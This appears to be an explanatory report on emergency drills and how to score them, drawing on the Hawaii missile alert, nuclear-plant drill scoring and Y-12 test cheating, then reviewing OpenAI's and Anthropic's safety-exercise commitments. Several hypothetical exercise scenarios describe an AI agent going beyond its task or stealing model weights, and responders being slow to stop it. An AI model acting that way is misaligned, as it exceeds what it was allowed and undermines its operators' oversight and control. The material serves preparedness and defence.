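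In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had people in the UK decide how much to pay for protection against extreme weather in ten invented seasons. For one group, about 58% of the warnings in the first nine seasons were false, compared with about a quarter for a group with accurate forecasts. The group with more false alarms paid less for protection after a warning, but the stated probability of extreme weather influenced people's payments much more than past false alarms did.

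The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real but modest at the false-alarm rates these researchers studied. That should not reassure anyone who holds unmarked drills, because 12 of them a year in the example above would leave more than 99% of alarms with no danger behind them, compared with 75% of tornado warnings. People may also forgive a false warning from a forecaster, who has usually seen a dangerous storm, more readily than one from a manager who knew there was no fire.

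### The Hawaii missile alert of 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which ended with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The state's emergency management agency was holding an internal exercise, and the officer who was meant to practise sending the alert believed the attack was real.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated the false alert, and McGinnis (2018) described its findings to senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*. The night supervisor had started the exercise by playing a recording that contained both the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" and the text of a live alert, including "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The night supervisor had mentioned the exercise to the day supervisor only minutes earlier and had given no written notice.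 The day supervisor assumed the night shift would run it and was not in the room. Nobody had to approve the message before the officer sent it.

Hawaii's emergency management agency first announced on social media at 8:20 that its alert was false, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. It sent a correction to the phones and broadcasters that had carried the alert 38 minutes after the alert went out. The checklist for the exercise had no step for withdrawing a false alert.

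This was the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, since the officer believed an alarm he should have recognised as an exercise. The other officers on duty did recognise it, perhaps because they noticed the word "exercise" or perhaps because they expected another drill. According to TV Technology's *Human Error, Poor Safeguards Contribute to False Missile Alarm, FCC Finds*, the FCC found that the state had been holding an "atypical number of no-notice drills", which made an error more likely. If the other officers had come to assume that every missile message was a drill, they were right that morning, but the same assumption would have been disastrous in an attack.

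The FCC recommended that agencies stop using the phrase "this is not a drill" in exercises, as the Associated Press reported in *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018). According to McGinnis, agencies should hold regular tests in a closed system that cannot reach the public, use software that clearly separates live messages from test messages, and have a second qualified person check any alert that would reach a large share of the population. They should also write procedures for correcting a false alert through the same channels that carried it.

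MPR News (2018) reported that Hawaii began to require two officers to validate every alert and test, and required that supervisors be told of every drill in advance. The state also stopped its missile drills. Stopping them ruled out another mix-up of the same kind, but it left officers without practice at a task they might have to perform within minutes. The closed test system that the FCC recommended would have protected the public while letting officers keep practicing.

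### Confidence in a plan that would fail

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for disasters that nobody had experience of managing, such as rebuilding society after a nuclear war or evacuating huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown. He calls these plans "fantasy documents" and argues that they have no chance of succeeding, but reassure the public and the organisations that write them that somebody is in control. One of his cases is companies' plans for cleaning up oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, made before the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil there in 1989.

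An exercise can make a bad plan more convincing. If the scenario contains only problems the plan can solve, the players will solve them, and managers will receive a report of success. Gwynne and colleagues (2017) warn of a "false sense of safety" when drills are easy or when staff help people through them. An AI company's plan for stolen model weights could easily become what Clarke calls a fantasy document if it assumed the company could recover every copy.

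Many organisations also hold drills mainly to comply with a rule. Gwynne and colleagues (2020) write that people often see evacuation drills as a troublesome "tick-box exercise", citing a study of schools. Rules encourage this attitude if they require a certain number of drills but no account of what anyone learned. In 2009, Canada's Auditor General found that 33% of government departments could not show that they had held even their compulsory yearly drill.

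Gwynne and colleagues still defend drills. Skills fade without practice, and a drill may be one of the few chances to measure whether a building's evacuation procedure works. Exercises also reveal faults, which should reduce false confidence. In a talk on testing for engineers who keep online services running, Alexander (2026) suggested sharing knowledge of the affected system afterwards with as many colleagues as possible. Even an easy success can be useful, since people who trust a procedure may stay calmer when they need it.

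An exercise will hide a plan's faults rather than reveal them if the plan has no chance to fail. Hawaii's officers could have practised sending the missile alert every day and become faster at it without discovering that they had no procedure for withdrawing it. One exercise that began with a false alert would have exposed the gap. Before an exercise, an AI company's managers could write down a result that would make them change the plan. If they can't think of one, the exercise will probably only reassure them.

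### Drills in a company full of alerts

Security staff at an AI company may receive far more alarms than people in an office building. Suppose they get 20 alerts a day, or 7,300 a year, and two a year are real. Each alert then has about a 0.03% chance of being real, and adding 12 unmarked drill alerts a year would barely change that. If these staff have become complacent, the false alarms are a much more likely cause than the drills.

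The company could raise the threshold for an alert, but it would then miss more real intrusions. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter warning times had roughly equal effects on tornado casualties, and doubted that forecasters could save lives by trading one kind of error for the other. The company could avoid this trade-off by using better information, for example by sending an urgent alert only if an account both reads an unusual file and starts a large transfer.

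The weather experiments suggest that alerts should also state how likely the danger is. For a common alert, the company can take this from its own records, for example by writing that three of the last 200 were real. It has no such record for the theft of model weights, so that alert should instead give the evidence, such as which account is copying files and how much data has left. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that openness can reduce scepticism about warnings. After a false alarm, the company could explain in two lines in the team's chat what set it off and why it was worth checking.

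Rare alarms need stricter rules than everyday alerts. A real emergency might require a message summoning the chief executive and the whole response team only once in several years, so even a few unmarked exercises would teach people to expect a drill. An exercise version of this message should carry a label at both the beginning and the end, and the company should remove any wording carried over from the live version that contradicts the label. Both the outgoing and incoming shift leads need written notice of the exercise. Unlabelled recognition tests with a dummy credential should be sent among the everyday alerts, where a few more make no difference.

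Exercise alerts can appear on the usual dashboard as long as the commands that players enter reach only test systems. In both exercises and real incidents, a second person should confirm any message to customers, the police or the public. Requiring the same approval to suspend one suspicious account would delay the response to a theft and prevent little harm, because an engineer can quickly restore the account. The company also needs a prepared correction for a false alert, and staff should practise sending it to everyone who received the original.

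Planners must choose between repeating a scenario, which shows whether people are improving, and trying new ones, which may reveal other faults. Gwynne and colleagues (2017) point out that organisations hold too few drills to do both well. One compromise is to keep the urgent step the same and change the circumstances. Every quarter, an engineer might have to cut off an account's access to the model weights, first because of a stolen password and next because an AI agent has gone beyond its task. In a third version, a suspicious transfer of the weights could turn out to be a researcher's legitimate backup, so that staff also practise restoring access and calling off the response.

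Skill decay seems to call for quarterly drills, and the cry-wolf effect is a weak reason to hold fewer if exercises are clearly labeled. Staff time and patience are more likely to limit how often drills can be held. Italian workplaces must hold an extra evacuation drill within the year if the last one revealed a series of deficiencies. An AI company could likewise add a drill after a failed one without changing its regular schedule.

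The company can also check for complacency directly, because its software records when someone opens each alert. If engineers open exercise alerts within five minutes but take longer every month to open other alerts, they are responding well only when they know somebody is watching. More drills would not solve that problem, and the company should reduce its false alarms first.

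## Scoring an exercise and correcting what it finds

To decide in advance what result would make them change a plan, managers need a way to measure that result, and many don't have one. According to Gwynne and colleagues, organisers of evacuation drills often pay little attention to recording key results, and the quality of the records depends heavily on the effort of whoever collects them. Even good scoring has little value unless somebody fixes the faults it reveals. Governments have held exercises that gave accurate warnings, then done too little about them before the real event.

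### Turning an objective into a score

An evaluator should score actions that an observer can see or a computer can log. Two observers might disagree about whether a team "communicated well", but they will probably agree on whether the engineer told the head of security which account was copying files. Before the exercise, planners have to set a time limit for each action and a standard for doing it correctly. The table gives invented examples for an exercise in which an account starts copying files it does not need.

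| Action | Clock starts when | Limit | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the alert | The alert appears on the dashboard | 5 minutes | The engineer on call opens it without a hint |
| Name the emergency | The engineer opens the alert | 10 minutes | The level of severity matches the written plan |
| Cut off the account | Someone names the emergency | 10 minutes | The account can no longer read the files, and no other account loses access |
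| Tell the head of security | Someone names the emergency | 15 minutes | The message gives the account, the files and the time |

In this example the engineer has up to 25 minutes to cut off the account, which is too long if a thief could copy the files in 20. Each clock starts when an earlier step ends, so one delay does not count as several failures. The evaluator should still record the total time, because any delay gives the thief more time to copy the files.

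Logs can show when the engineer opened the alert and when the account lost access. Observers have to record what the logs miss, so the company might place one beside the engineer and another on the managers' call. They should write down what people said and when, and judge it afterwards. A second person can then independently score a sample of the same records. *Successfully Securing a Classroom Door in a Lockdown* (Martaindale, Sandel and Duron, 2023) used this method in a trial of door locks. One researcher scored all the videos and another scored a quarter of them, and they agreed completely on who had failed to secure the door.

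Finally, the evaluator compares the results with the limits and with earlier exercises. Scores from different exercises are comparable only if the scenarios are similarly difficult, because a planner can raise any score by choosing an easier scenario. Security teams can do the same with simulated phishing emails by making them easier to spot.

### How American nuclear plants score their drills

American nuclear power plants have scored drills in much this way since 2000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that oversees them, tracks a "drill/exercise performance" indicator for each site. It covers three tasks: classifying the emergency into one of the official levels, notifying state or local authorities, and recommending whether people nearby should shelter or leave. The indicator includes real emergencies as well as drills.

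Each time staff have to do one of these tasks counts as an "opportunity". A general emergency, the most serious level, creates four because staff have to classify it, notify the authorities, work out a recommendation and pass on that recommendation.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, publishes the detailed rules. Under NEI (2013), staff should classify an emergency within 15 minutes after the available readings reach the threshold for an emergency level. They then have another 15 minutes to contact the first outside agency. They may not treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period to repair the plant and avoid declaring an emergency.

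The classification must match the plant's approved plan to count as accurate. The notification form should include the emergency level, the wind direction and speed, whether radioactive material is escaping, and whether the event is a drill. A small error in the wind speed doesn't matter unless it would change the advice to the public. Declaring an emergency when no threshold has been reached counts as a failure, so a team cannot score well by treating every fault as an emergency.

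The formula is simple:

Score = 100 × (opportunities handled correctly and on time in the last eight quarters) ÷ (all opportunities in those quarters)

In one of the guideline's worked examples, staff succeeded in 75 of 84 opportunities, or 89.3%. The pass level is 90%, so one more success would have been enough. NEI has since revised the guideline, but the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), in force since January 2025, gives the same formula and levels.

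A plant that scores 90% or more is in the "green" band and can correct its own mistakes under routine inspection. A score below 90% is "white", and one below 70% is "yellow". A white score brings an extra inspection. Under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), inspectors check that the plant understands the causes and extent of the problem and has corrected it promptly and effectively. The NRC carried out such an inspection at the Clinton plant in Illinois even though the plant's immediate corrections had already brought its score back to green (NRC, 2001). The inspectors also looked into an error in how the plant had evaluated its score.

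Several rules make the score harder to manipulate. A plant must say in advance which drills will count, and it cannot remove an opportunity afterwards because staff did badly. If a controller coaches someone to the right answer, the opportunity counts as a failure. An AI company could use the same rule to train and assess staff in one exercise, since a hint lets the exercise continue but the coached answer earns no credit.

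A plant could still coach one good team through several "dress rehearsals" and then count only its final performance. The NRC foresaw this and added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the last eight quarters. That share should be at least 80%. The NRC also worried that a plant with a falling score could hold more drills to raise it, but decided that such a plant needed the extra practice.

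The 90% level has a weak statistical basis. NRC staff reviewed inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997, estimated that each exercise included ten opportunities, and assumed success wherever the inspectors reported no significant problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of about 96%. The staff then used the square root of that percentage, 9.7, as the standard deviation, subtracted it from the success rate to get about 87%, and rounded up to 90%.

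The NRC concedes that this may not be rigorous. The square root of a success rate does not measure how much the rate varies. For a plant with 120 opportunities, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. The 90% level is better understood as a judgement by experts from the NRC, the states and the industry, who agreed it was a high but workable standard.

Plants now almost always meet the 90% threshold. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that every indicator that left the green band between 2015 and 2024 concerned disturbances in plant operation, so no drill score fell below 90% in those ten years. Staff may have become very good at these tasks, or plants may have become good at the drills they choose to count, and the score cannot show which. When the NRC tested the indicator on data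 from 70 plants, low scores generally matched plants whose emergency preparation was already known to be getting worse, but that is not evidence of how those plants would perform in an accident.

Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that NRC inspectors will review the plants' evaluation of drills every two years instead of every year. The NRC's staff also proposed checking reported scores during other inspections instead of in a separate one, because the separate inspection had found very few violations.

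An AI company could adopt the rules more easily than the numbers. Nuclear plants have emergency levels that staff can look up from instrument readings. A company without such levels would first have to write them, for example by deciding how much evidence is needed to classify a suspicious transfer as a suspected theft. Otherwise, an evaluator could not judge whether a classification was correct.

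### How little a few successes prove

Suppose engineers at an AI company practise cutting off an account ten times and succeed every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result is still consistent with a true success rate of only 74%, which would produce ten successes in a row about 5% of the time.

If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p* raised to the power *n*. The lowest rate still compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%, so it equals 0.05 raised to the power 1/*n*.

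| Successes in a row | Lowest true success rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A company therefore needs 29 successes in a row to support a claim of 90% reliability. If the engineers fail once, it needs 46 attempts in total. One team that drills every quarter would take more than seven years to reach 29 successes. Six engineers who each drill every quarter would reach 29 in about 15 months, but the result would describe the group, and one of the six could still be much less reliable than the others.

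The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and happen under the same conditions as a real incident. Ten successes by one engineer on weekday mornings are weak evidence that a colleague would succeed at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

The nuclear indicator uses two years of results partly for this reason. The NRC estimated that a typical plant would have about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over two years. A plant with a true success rate of 85% would score at least 90% about 40% of the time with 20 opportunities, but only about 8% of the time with 120.

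A company that runs few drills can learn more from them by recording times as well as passes. If the limit is 15 minutes, ten attempts that took four to six minutes are more reassuring than ten that took 13 to 15. Even one failure can be informative. If an engineer cannot stop a job because her account lacks the permission, that one attempt proves the fault. A small programme of exercises is therefore much more useful for finding faults than for certifying that a company is ready.

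### Measuring what a tabletop achieves

Tabletop exercises involve fewer actions that can be timed, and researchers have mostly evaluated them by asking participants what they thought. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed the research on exercises for health emergencies in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017). Participants generally reported knowing more and feeling more confident afterwards, and exercises helped organisations find gaps in their plans. But most of the studies relied on participants' own ratings, and few could connect an exercise with a better response to a real emergency.

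In a later study, Skryabina and colleagues asked health workers about their response to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in exercises beforehand felt better prepared. This evidence is closer to what a company needs because the emergency was real, but it still measures how prepared workers felt. Workers who volunteer for exercises may also be more confident to begin with.

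Better technology has not yet solved the problem. Vykopal and colleagues had software that timed each team's progress, but they drew their published lessons from participants' questionnaires and from group discussions with eight instructors.

Participants' confidence is a poor measure of their performance because an easy exercise can raise it and a useful one can lower it. Executives who discover in a tabletop exercise that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a model should leave less confident than they arrived.

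A facilitator can measure this kind of confusion directly. Before the discussion, each player could privately write down who has authority to order a shutdown and how to reach that person at night. If twelve players write four different names, the company has a result that doesn't depend on anyone's mood. It can ask again without warning three months later to see whether the answers agree.

### When players know the test in advance

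The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, its guards defended the site against four mock attacks. The site's manager became suspicious when the guards won all four, because computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two.

The Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for Y-12, investigated. Its Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions. The order of the attacks was secret, but the inspectors found that anyone who had seen the simulations could have recognised from early events which attack was starting. They concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

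The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, or had replaced poorly prepared guards with better ones. Guards had parked trucks where they would provide cover. Some had disabled the laser equipment that registers a simulated fatal shot, by taking out the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

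The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them. Two employees accused of passing on secrets denied it and said colleagues might have mistaken ordinary training at the most vulnerable buildings for a leak. That could explain some of the older cases, but not why two guards saw the simulations in 2003.

Wackenhut, which employed the guards, also helped plan the tests and so had access to the scenarios. Its fee depended partly on its performance. The inspectors recommended that DOE reconsider whether one contractor should both provide the guards and help plan the tests, and that it add controls to keep the guards from learning the scenarios.

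Y-12 had another leak in 2012. After a security breach that July, DOE sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge. The DOE Office of Inspector General confirmed that someone had given the written test, with the answers, to many of the people who were about to take it. According to AP's *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, investigators thought similar leaks might have gone undiscovered at other sites.

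Evaluators can also misreport results. Department of Energy (2013) describes an evaluator who told senior officials that a group of agents had shown their competence, although the agents had left parts of the tests unfinished or lacked some of the necessary knowledge. Investigators could not determine why the evaluator had done so. A company can keep the raw records so that a second evaluator can check the score.

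The NRC oversees commercial nuclear plants, which are separate from DOE's weapons sites. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant operators will lead their own mock attacks after 2028 while the NRC observes. The NRC will also stop labelling the outcomes "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, argued that operators know their plants better and can make the scenarios more realistic. He also argued that without the labels, both sides will concentrate on learning instead of winning.

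Removing the labels reduces the reason to cheat. But the change gives operators more opportunity to cheat, since the same company will help plan the attack and then defend against it, as Wackenhut did. The NRC plans to keep choosing the target and already reviews scenarios that operators write, so the risk of cheating will depend in large part on how carefully operators keep their planners and guards apart.

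Y-12's manager noticed the leak because he had a prediction to compare with the result. An AI company could do the same by asking a few engineers who will not take part to estimate, before the exercise, how long each step should take. If the team finishes in a quarter of that time, someone should check who opened the scenario files. The planners should not report to the manager whose team they are testing, and nobody's bonus should depend on the score. A leak matters much less in a training session, where players may benefit from knowing the scenario.

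### Three exercises whose warnings came true

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials met in Louisiana to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans and trapped many of the people who had not left. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later. In *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that officials had not fully applied the lessons of Pam. Follow-up workshops had been delayed, partly for lack of money, and officials had not arranged enough buses and drivers for residents without cars. The exercise still helped rescuers, who used plans from it to search by boat and treat the people they brought out.

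In October 2016, about 950 people from the United Kingdom's government, health service and local emergency bodies spent three days responding to an invented influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, reported that the country's plans and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. By the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, officials had finished acting on only eight of the report's 22 detailed lessons.

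The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had failed to learn enough from its exercises. The government had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Cygnus scenario also began when influenza was already widespread, so the players practised coping with a pandemic but not stopping one. Even if officials had acted on all 22 lessons, they would have had no rehearsed system for mass testing and contact tracing. Officials did draft emergency legislation after Cygnus, which the government later adapted for Covid-19.

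The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019 with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. A draft of the after-action report, which the New York Times published in March 2020, described confusion over which agency was in charge, too little money, and shortages of protective equipment that the United States could not quickly make.

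| Exercise | Time until the real emergency | Problem that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | 13 months | Transport for people without cars |
| Cygnus | More than three years | 14 of 22 lessons incomplete |
| Crimson Contagion | About five months | Unclear leadership and scarce equipment |

Five months was enough time to decide which agency would lead, but not to build mask factories. British officials had more than three years and still had not finished acting on most of the lessons, so lack of time doesn't fully explain the delay. They had other urgent work, and a pandemic seemed less urgent until it arrived. An AI company may have the same problem when the engineers who could fix a fault are also preparing a product release.

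These three cases show that a large, realistic exercise can identify a serious weakness without giving anyone the money, authority or deadline to fix it. They cannot show how often organisations ignore an exercise's findings, because the cases are famous for the disasters that followed, and an exercise whose lessons prevent a disaster does not lead to an inquiry report. Hindsight also makes the right warnings look more obvious than they were among dozens of others, and nobody can calculate how many lives the missing corrections would have saved.

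### When the best fix is a simpler lock

Changing the equipment is sometimes a better response to a mistake in a drill than more training, which organisations often choose. Martaindale and colleagues randomly assigned 95 university students to one of two common types of classroom lock. One locks from inside the room at the push of a button, and the other locks with a key from the hallway side.

The researchers first showed each participant how to lock the door. The participant then waited at a desk 35 feet from the door, about as far away as a teacher usually is, until someone in the hallway fired a gun loaded with blanks. This was the signal to rush to the door, and another blank went off while the participant tried to lock it.

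Three of the 53 people with the push button failed the task, compared with 13 of the 42 with the key. Those with the key could fail by leaving it in the outside of the door, or by locking the door while they were still in the hallway, where the gunman was supposed to be. Martaindale's *Putting the Lock in Lockdown* gives average times of 6.59 seconds for the button and 11.18 seconds for the key. These averages exclude everyone who failed, so they understate the key's disadvantage.

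The sample was small, so the true failure rate with a key could be from 18% to 47%. Locking a real classroom would probably be harder, because the participants had an empty room and a single key, whereas a teacher may have to search through a bunch of keys with frightened children in the way. At Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 21 people in 2022, teachers could lock the classrooms only from the hallway, with a key.

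The trial compared two locks, but no group practised repeatedly with the key, so its results don't establish whether drills would have eliminated the difference. A simpler lock also helps people the drills didn't train. A substitute teacher may have no key and may never have attended a drill, and a pupil can push a button if the teacher is hurt. The main drawback is that pupils can lock a teacher out, although most of these locks open with a key from the hallway.

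If engineers keep making mistakes in a long series of commands for isolating a server, the company could combine the commands into one tested script. That would help the newest person on call as well as the best trained. A simple control is also easier to use by mistake or for sabotage, so the company should record who uses it and make its effects easy to reverse. Before scheduling more training, managers can ask whether they could remove the step or, if not, simplify it.

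### Owner, deadline and retest

Each correction needs a test of whether it worked, as well as the owner and deadline that an improvement plan gives it. The table shows how a company might handle faults found in the exercise where an engineer took 52 minutes to stop an AI agent.

| Fault | Correction | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contact list named someone who had changed teams | Draw the list automatically from staff records | Head of infrastructure | 30 days | Call five names at random on a Sunday |
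| The engineer's account could not stop research jobs | Give everyone on call that permission | Head of research | 7 days | Have each of them stop a test job |
| The engineer was busy and opened the alert after six minutes | Send urgent alerts to a second person as well | Head of security | 14 days | Send a test alert during a busy shift |

The owner of a correction must be able to make it. An engineer cannot give herself permission to stop other people's research, so assigning her that task would make the list of corrections look complete without fixing the problem. The owner should also look for the same fault elsewhere, as a nuclear plant has to after a white score. If one engineer's account lacks a permission, other accounts probably do too.

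The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of a civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six months, stating who will do what. A company can correct most faults faster than that, and it should put a temporary measure in place if the permanent fix will take long. For example, someone could check a faulty contact list by hand every Friday until it is fixed.

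The NRC considered scoring plants on whether they completed corrections on time, but rejected the idea because plants recorded corrections differently and had no common definition of "on time". A single company can set its own definition. It should still avoid rewarding people just for closing items by the deadline, because an item's owner could then close it by adding a paragraph to the plan, without showing that the fault is fixed. Someone other than the owner should run the retest, and the item should stay open until the correction passes.

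How much to retest depends on the kind of fault. A computer permission either works or doesn't, so one successful attempt from each account is nearly enough, plus another after any large software change. A person's skill varies, and one success is compatible with a true success rate of only 5%. If an engineer misread the evidence, several people need to try different versions of the problem over the following months.

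Some corrections will not be worth making. An executive should then accept the risk in writing, with the reasons and a date for reconsidering it, so that the next team to find the fault knows it was left in place deliberately. The NRC does not accept a good result in the next exercise as proof that an earlier problem is solved. Under its assessment manual (NRC, 2026), if a plant's score returns to green before the extra inspection is finished, the agency opens a separate finding to keep the problem on record until inspectors have looked at the cause.

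## What AI companies and governments rehearse now

OpenAI and Anthropic each promised in writing to rehearse emergencies, but their later policies omit the promise. The companies may still hold exercises, and OpenAI has said it does, but a written promise lets employees, auditors and journalists ask whether the company kept it. Neither company's policies describe how any exercise went.

### OpenAI's safety drills

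OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would manage catastrophic risks from its models. It provided for "safety drills" to build "muscle memory" by letting staff practise default responses to foreseeable emergencies. The Safety Advisory Group was to call for the drills, and the framework recommended at least one a year.

OpenAI also wanted to test its response against "the pressures of our business or our culture". This was sensible, because an executive who has to delay a profitable release will feel those pressures.

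One drill a year would have done little to maintain a skill. The advisory group's membership was also due to rotate every year, so a member might have taken part in only one drill, perhaps in the last month of their term.

The same framework gives two examples of how the company would handle a dangerous model. In one, staff find a better way of prompting models and forecast that the next model will reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks within six months. The advisory group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, the board does not object, and the safeguards are good enough. A smooth example is fine for illustrating a procedure, which was OpenAI's purpose, but it would be too easy as an exercise. A planner could make it harder by keeping the forecast and having the chief executive doubt it, or by having the safeguards fail their audit a week before the release.

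In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The new version's list of changes includes the decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of "continuously red-teaming and assessing the effectiveness of our safeguards". In red-teaming, experts attack a company's own systems to find weaknesses.

There is a reasonable case for this change. A filter that blocks dangerous requests works all the time, while a drill shows how a few people performed on one day. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, so a yearly drill could soon have become outdated. If the choice is between a better safeguard and more training, the trial of classroom locks supports choosing the safeguard.

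But red-teaming and drills mostly test different things. A red team can find out whether a monitoring tool detects an attack without learning who would act on the alert or how long they would take. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's tools flagged odd activity hours before responders began stopping the test runs. A red-team exercise that ended with the alert would have counted as a success without measuring that delay.

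Some of the evidence that OpenAI suggested collecting on its safeguards is closer to a drill score. It includes the response times of staff who monitor use of the models and the time taken to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). It also includes studies of whether people with the right expertise "reliably understand and act on monitor flags before significant harm occurred". Such a study could amount to a functional exercise. However, OpenAI listed all of these as illustrations and did not commit to any of them.

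An exercise could also test much of the decision process in OpenAI's 2025 framework. The chief executive, "or a person designated by them", makes the final decisions. The leadership can act without the advisory group, and the board can reverse a decision. Staff can ask the group for an urgent review if a severe risk develops quickly, but OpenAI set no time limit for that review. A tabletop could show whether players know who the designated person is that week. This would matter most if a model reached a "critical" level, because OpenAI has promised to halt further development then until it has specified adequate safeguards.

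OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan but does not mention drills or exercises. Under the plan, staff decide whether an event counts as an incident, judge its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams then contain the incident, investigate its cause and work on longer-term fixes. Afterwards, OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record lessons and deal with unfinished corrections.

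Optional reviews are an unreliable way to correct faults. The people who decide whether to hold one may be busy with the next release, and a minor incident can reveal the same missing permission as a major one. OpenAI might review every serious incident, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

OpenAI also has a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents. A theft of model weights by an AI agent could plausibly fall under both plans, and a tabletop exercise would show whether each team expected the other to take the lead. Players might also disagree about how serious an event was. The 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For the risks in its 2026 framework, OpenAI set a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Both definitions describe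 risk, but staff in the first hour of an incident need signs they can observe to judge how serious it is. The response plan may contain severity levels based on such signs, but the public framework gives neither the levels nor a time limit for choosing one.

### Anthropic's readiness exercises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more specific about what it would rehearse. In version 2.1 of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised to write procedures for pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold, responding to security incidents involving model weights, and dealing with severe jailbreaks or flaws in released models, if necessary by restricting access. It added, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

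This correctly puts procedures before exercises. But Anthropic did not say how often it would hold exercises, what kind they would be, or what result would count as ready, so one two-hour discussion of each scenario would arguably have kept the promise.

The policy also called for an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic had followed its main procedural commitments. A reviewer could have asked when each exercise took place and what faults it exposed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps the outside review but no longer lists exercises among its governance commitments, so a reviewer who checks Anthropic against that list has no reason to ask about them.

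The promise probably disappeared in February 2026 with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as "a comprehensive rewrite". The updates just before and after it were small and concerned other matters. Anthropic may still hold exercises. In the newest policy, it says that it wanted to limit the document to its most central measures and that it deals with some legal duties in separate documents, which may cover exercises. Still, the omission suggests that Anthropic no longer counts exercises among its most central measures.

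| Policy | What it contains on exercises | How often |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Safety drills for foreseeable emergencies | At least yearly, as a recommendation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A decision to give drills lower priority | Not stated |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | A response plan, with no mention of exercises | Not stated |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Exercises for three kinds of incident | Not stated |
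| Anthropic, July 2026 | No exercises among the governance commitments | Not stated |

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic would need to rehearse. Version 2.1 required the company to pause training after certain test results until its security was good enough. Under version 3.4, its firmest promises to delay a highly capable model depend on competitors. One applies if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Another applies if every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that its model is safe. Anthropic would also "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

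Under the old rule, an exercise could begin with the test result and measure how quickly staff stopped the training run. Under the new rule, executives first have to agree on what their competitors are doing, probably from rumours and incomplete reports. Executives need to practise this more than engineers need to practise stopping a run, but the evidence on exercises is weakest for this kind of skill.

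### Planning for the day after

AI companies also prepare for the political consequences of a disaster. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for the news site Axios that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

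An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it does not regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement shows that the company still runs some form of exercise after the 2025 decision. The wording suggests tabletops, though "work through" might cover something more practical. The statement does not cover who takes part, how often the exercises happen, or what OpenAI has changed as a result.

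According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives did not expect any regulation to pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. They assumed that Democrats, stronger after the November elections, would try to shut down AI quickly but find it difficult.

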